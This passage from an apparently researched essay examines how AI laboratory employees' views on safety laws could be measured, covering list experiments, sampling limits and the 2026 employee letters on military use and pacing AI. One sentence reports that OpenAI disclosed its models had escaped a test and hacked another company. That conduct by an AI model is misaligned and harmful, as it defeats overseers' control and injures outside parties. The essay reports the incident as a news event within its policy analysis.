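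The remark still makes it less likely that most of that company's safety staff opposed the bill. A safety researcher often hears colleagues' opinions on this subject, and this one had nothing obvious to gain by misleading a journalist anonymously.

### Asking without exposing anyone

Some employees might hide their opinion even in an anonymous survey, because they don't believe it is anonymous. A list experiment avoids this problem by never asking for that opinion directly. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. The control group reads four harmless statements, such as "I usually cycle to work" or "My team should publish more papers", and reports only how many they agree with. The treatment group does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, such as "California should have enacted SB 1047".

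Suppose people in the control group agree with 2.1 statements on average, and people in the treatment group agree with 2.7. The groups are alike apart from chance differences, so the extra 0.6 must come from the fifth statement, which means 60 percent of people agree with it. If a respondent answers "three", nobody can tell whether the statement about SB 1047 is one of the three.

The drawback of a list experiment is that the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If each group has *n* people and their answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is √(*s*²/*n* + *s*²/*n*). With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.1. The margin of error is about twice that, or 20 percentage points, so if the estimate were 60 percent, true support could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. Asking the same 400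 people directly would give a margin of about 5 points. A list experiment would need about 3,100 people in each group to match that.

Detecting hidden support is harder still, because the researcher also needs a direct question for comparison. If she asks a third group of 200 people directly and 40 percent say they support the bill, the list then suggests that another 20 percent support it secretly. The margin of error on that difference is about 21 points, so there may be no hidden support. A survey of this size could easily fail to detect that a fifth of a laboratory's staff were concealing their support.

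The harmless statements should include one that few people agree with, because anyone who agrees with all five statements on the list reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one. The experiment also fails if a political statement in the list changes how people count the others. List experiments can still be very useful with enough people, as in Bursztyn and colleagues' Saudi study. Nobody appears to have published one on AI laboratory staff.

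### Why laboratories are hard to sample

There is no public list of frontier laboratory staff. Pew and University College London had to build their lists of researchers from conferences and published papers, which would miss most engineers and nearly all sales and operations staff. Searching professional networking sites would find more of them, but people who work on secret projects may not describe their jobs there. An invitation sent to a work address goes through the employer's systems, and communications rules may make staff wary of answering.

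Anonymity is also harder to promise in a small workplace. A survey that asks for a person's team, gender and years of service may collect enough to identify the only woman on a team of twelve who joined before 2022. Omitting those questions protects her, but prevents the pollster from distinguishing safety researchers from other staff or checking whether the sample resembles the company. O'Donovan and colleagues expect access to get worse as more AI research moves to companies, which have more reason to be secretive.

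A high response rate would help more than a huge number of volunteers. Suppose a university invites 400 randomly chosen employees of one laboratory, 280 of them answer, and 60 percent of those support a bill. Support among all 400 would then be between 42 percent, if everyone who didn't answer opposed the bill, and 72 percent, if they all favoured it. With a response rate of 4 percent, as in the University College London survey, the same calculation would allow almost any result.

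To draw that sample, the university would need a complete staff list, which only the company could supply. The university could then collect the answers on its own computers and publish only the totals. A company that supports a bill might agree to this and enjoy the publicity if its staff were enthusiastic. A company lobbying against the bill would be helping to find out whether its own employees disagree with its position.

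## What did the 2026 employee statement on pacing AI reveal?

AI lab employees signed two large public letters in 2026. The February letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", was about military contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", and his department was pressing Google and OpenAI to allow the same uses. In the letter, employees of Google and OpenAI urged the leaders of both companies to refuse too.

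The signers wrote that the government was setting the companies against each other by making each one afraid that its rival would agree first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they added, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They wanted the staff of rival companies to have common knowledge of where they all stood, which the letter called "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

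The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They checked that every signer worked at Google or OpenAI, but let people keep their names off the public list.

More than 200 people had signed the letter by the evening of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450 signatories. Almost 400 were from Google, and about half of all signatories were anonymous. By March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). This growth is consistent with people waiting for others to sign first, though many may simply have heard about the letter from the news.

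The letter's 900 signers opposed a demand from their own government while their employers were still negotiating over it. They were a tiny share of the two companies' staff, since Google's parent alone employs almost 200,000 people, and the letter did not concern safety legislation. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic. OpenAI then made a deal with the Pentagon that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater".

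### The July request

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company. The signers wrote that the leading AI companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need more time, but competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

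The signers didn't define these tools, which could include anything from a treaty to a way of checking how a rival uses its chips. They also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don’t want a pause".

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's general counsel the year before, but this time it was on the same side as Encode. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

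Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the statement. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, had also signed by 2 August, when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the total as 1,324 signatories.

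The senior names at the top of the list did not include Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk or Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Their absence does not show that they all disagreed, since Altman said in a podcast interview released the same day that the world might have to pace AI development. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the statement, thought the only laboratory "conspicuously missing" was xAI, by then part of SpaceX (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

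Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that help build their successors, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

### Counting the signatures

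In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signers in a copy of the list saved on the day of publication. Of these, 267 (24 percent) were anonymous. Almost half of all signers worked at Anthropic.

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated the share of each company's employees who had signed. He searched the website for each company's name the same evening, then divided the number of matches by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

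| Company | Signers in the saved copy | Signers on Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted | unknown |

LinkedIn is a poor substitute for a staff list because some people never create a profile, others forget to update theirs after leaving, and contractors may list the company they're contracted to as their employer. Searching a web page for a company's name can also count some people twice.

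The Google figure has a bigger problem because Trask compared 199 signers from all over Google, including its cloud business, with the staff of Google DeepMind alone. If half the signers worked outside DeepMind, about 1 percent of DeepMind's staff signed. The 199 signers make up about 0.1 percent of everyone at Google's parent company.

The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large to come from errors in LinkedIn's employee counts. For OpenAI's share to match Anthropic's, OpenAI would have to employ only about 3,600 people, roughly a third of the number on LinkedIn.

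The share of employees who support any actual law could be higher than these percentages, because many people who never saw the statement, or never sign anything, might like the law. It could also be lower, because people could sign the statement and still oppose every bill in Congress. Dean Ball, the sceptic of AI regulation who helped AIPI rewrite its poll on SB 1047 and later joined OpenAI, signed the statement. He said he didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

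The list of signatories grew by only 190 names, or 17 percent, in the five days after publication, which is some evidence that few employees were just waiting for others to sign first. If thousands had been, seeing more than a thousand names appear at once should have prompted many of them to sign. But they may have been on holiday, or may have already decided when the statement circulated privately.

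### What the signers disagreed about

Seventy signers, about 6 percent, had left public comments when akrolsmir saved the list. They probably felt more strongly than the other signers, but even they wanted very different things.

Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to automate AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but wanted to be able to slow down if it became so.

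Some signers worried about what they were asking for. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and that he signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his support conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with technology this powerful.

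They also disagreed about who should act. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately and thought voluntary commitments were not enough. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with stronger transparency rules at home, which is close to what SB 53 already does. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, insisted that America keep its lead over other countries, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.

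A legislator could therefore quote a signer for or against almost any bill. Few of the commenters asked for a law. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving more research to safety, not doing less research. Her version of pacing might not need any government tools.

### Too soft or too restrictive

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause. He objected to its opening remark that a better future was "not guaranteed". He said experts disagreed about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation was 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, and that engineers who disagreed similarly about a bridge would close it immediately. He also saw no use for "security measures" against machines that could improve themselves. He would have asked for an option to stop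 before automated research accelerated out of control.

Soares still called the statement progress and was glad that so many insiders had admitted that society might need to buy time. Mowshowitz agreed with much of the criticism but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. If he is right, the soft wording raised the number of signers, and the number willing to sign Soares's version would have better measured how many employees were seriously afraid.

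People who opposed slowing AI also attacked the statement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini asking why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason. But they had no answer to what America should do if China refused to take part, and some would then have wanted it to keep going.

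Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the signers' companies that "they could just stop". This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who runs one of them, but much less fair to a junior engineer. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to rivals who carried on, and the danger might be almost as great as before. But competition doesn't excuse everything, because a company can delay one model without stopping altogether.

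Critics also suspected the large laboratories of using safety to keep out competitors. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that laboratory heads gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. This is good evidence that the heads of the laboratories didn't invent the fear for profit, but the companies could still prefer a version of pacing that suits them.

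Zuckerberg attacked his rivals on the day the statement came out, saying that their discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He wanted powerful AI to be widely available, so that a few companies and governments could not control it. Four days earlier, technology companies had published a letter defending models with open weights. The 235 companies that signed it include Y Combinator and OpenAI, which signed later. Signing both the letter and the employee statement is consistent, since a government could let companies publish their current models and still prepare to slow down the most advanced research.

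### Hidden support, changed minds or permission

Far more AI lab employees signed the 2026 statement than supported SB 1047 in 2024, when about 120 current and former employees did so. The number from OpenAI rose 22-fold, from 15 to 330, but the company also grew much larger. If it had 1,500 employees in 2024, the share of its staff who signed only tripled, from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

SB 1047 was also much harder to support, because it was a specific bill that OpenAI had formally opposed. *Pacing the Frontier* endorsed no particular rule, and signing it annoyed none of OpenAI's leaders. The rise in signatures therefore doesn't mean that support for legislation rose as much.

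A comparison with October 2025 has a similar problem. That month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Only 15 employees of the three largest laboratories signed, six at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, and none of them was a leader, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). A ban would have stopped work their employers were openly trying to do.

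Many employees may have supported pacing privately for years and come forward only when they could do so together. The anonymous signers are the clearest evidence for this, because they supported the request but withheld their names. Their share was about half that of the February letter, which suggests that people found the July statement safer to sign. But dozens of the anonymous signers worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive agreed with them, so they were probably more worried about strangers online, future employers or the government than about their managers.

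Others changed their minds, or at least became more worried. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that AI was moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years measuring what AI could do and still found the recent pace a shock. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the OpenAI incident a "clear and undeniable warning sign". But that incident can't be why everyone signed. The organisers had probably started before OpenAI disclosed it, because a week is very little time to agree on a text with two companies and collect more than a thousand signatures.

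Executives had also made signing much safer for employees. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. The same month, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. An OpenAI employee who signed in July did so alongside the company's chief scientist, and was repeating the company's own position in words it had helped to write.

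The share of employees who signed at each company fits this explanation. It was highest at Anthropic, where Amodei, the chief executive, signed, lower at OpenAI, which endorsed the statement without Altman's signature, and lower still at Google, which said nothing. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its share would probably have been the highest even if Amodei had kept quiet. The 62 signers at Meta are more informative because Zuckerberg was publicly arguing against their position, although they too had the support of a chief scientist.

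Employees sometimes sign letters that their leaders have not endorsed, as Google's staff did in February. They supplied almost 400 of the first 450 signatures, about twice as many as they gave the July statement. Military contracts may matter to more people at Google than automated AI research does.

Permission from executives is probably the main reason the July list was so long. AI's rapid improvement also mattered, because it had led the executives to change their position. Some people who signed had surely been private supporters already, but nobody asked the signers what they had thought a year earlier, so the number is unknown.

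### September's resignation

Scientists at AI labs became much blunter in September. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Ball warned in a personal essay that people could lose control of AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Both men had signed the statement in July and were still at OpenAI when they wrote this.

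Jacob Coxon, another signer, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), so speaking out probably cost him a lot of money.

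He claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately" (Coxon). This is the most direct description of a gap between what senior laboratory staff say in private and in public. But he named nobody, and the gap he described concerned their fear rather than their support for a law.

Some of Coxon's colleagues then spoke less cautiously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), chief executive Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei's agreement probably made it easier for employees to support a departing critic.

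A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable. This went further than the July statement, which had asked only for the means to slow down. Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone.

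### The backlash

The US government was unmoved. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China wouldn't. President Trump later called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Safety advocates also faced many attacks on Twitter. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets into nine kinds of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the tweets came from accounts connected to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or the super PAC network Leading the Future.

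Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, so he is not neutral. He also searched for these attacks, so his collection can't show how common they were compared with praise. He admits that well-funded groups were promoting safety too, and that some of the attackers had no known links to the industry. But he shows that speaking up in large numbers didn't remove the stigma.

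### Words and bills

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman, said that technology companies had long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. An OpenAI employee who signed the employee statement in July might not have known about that lobbying, let alone approved of it.

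The LessWrong post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) complains that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more powerful models after promising to pace the frontier, just as they had after signing the 2023 statement on extinction. It concludes that people should ignore whatever the laboratories say about risk. That conclusion is too strong, because the releases can't show whether a company is sincere. A company that thinks slowing down works only if everybody does it would also keep releasing models. Lobbying against audits is better evidence, because a law requiring audits would also bind the company's rivals.

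On 3 September, the state legislators who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, including Wiener and Bores, asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let outsiders verify it. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The employees, by contrast, had asked the government for help because companies could not slow down alone. Companies had a legal reason to hesitate, since a lawsuit filed that month accused four of them of already having an illegal agreement of this kind.

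Amodei (2026) returned to legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposed principles for a law include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that they also include placing outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay shows that a company can slow down a little on its own, as Sinofsky had said.

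These principles are much more specific than the July request, but they are one signer's opinion and still not a bill. Other executives had asked for specific rules too. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly asked Congress for safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September.

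The employees have done nothing similar as a group. Congressman Ted Lieu linked their statement to his proposed "kill switch" bill for AI, but they had not endorsed it. Between July and early December 2026, no large group of laboratory employees appears to have publicly supported the FRONTIER Act or any other named bill. Some signers may well support one, and the organisers could find out by sending them all a bill's text and asking who would sign in support.
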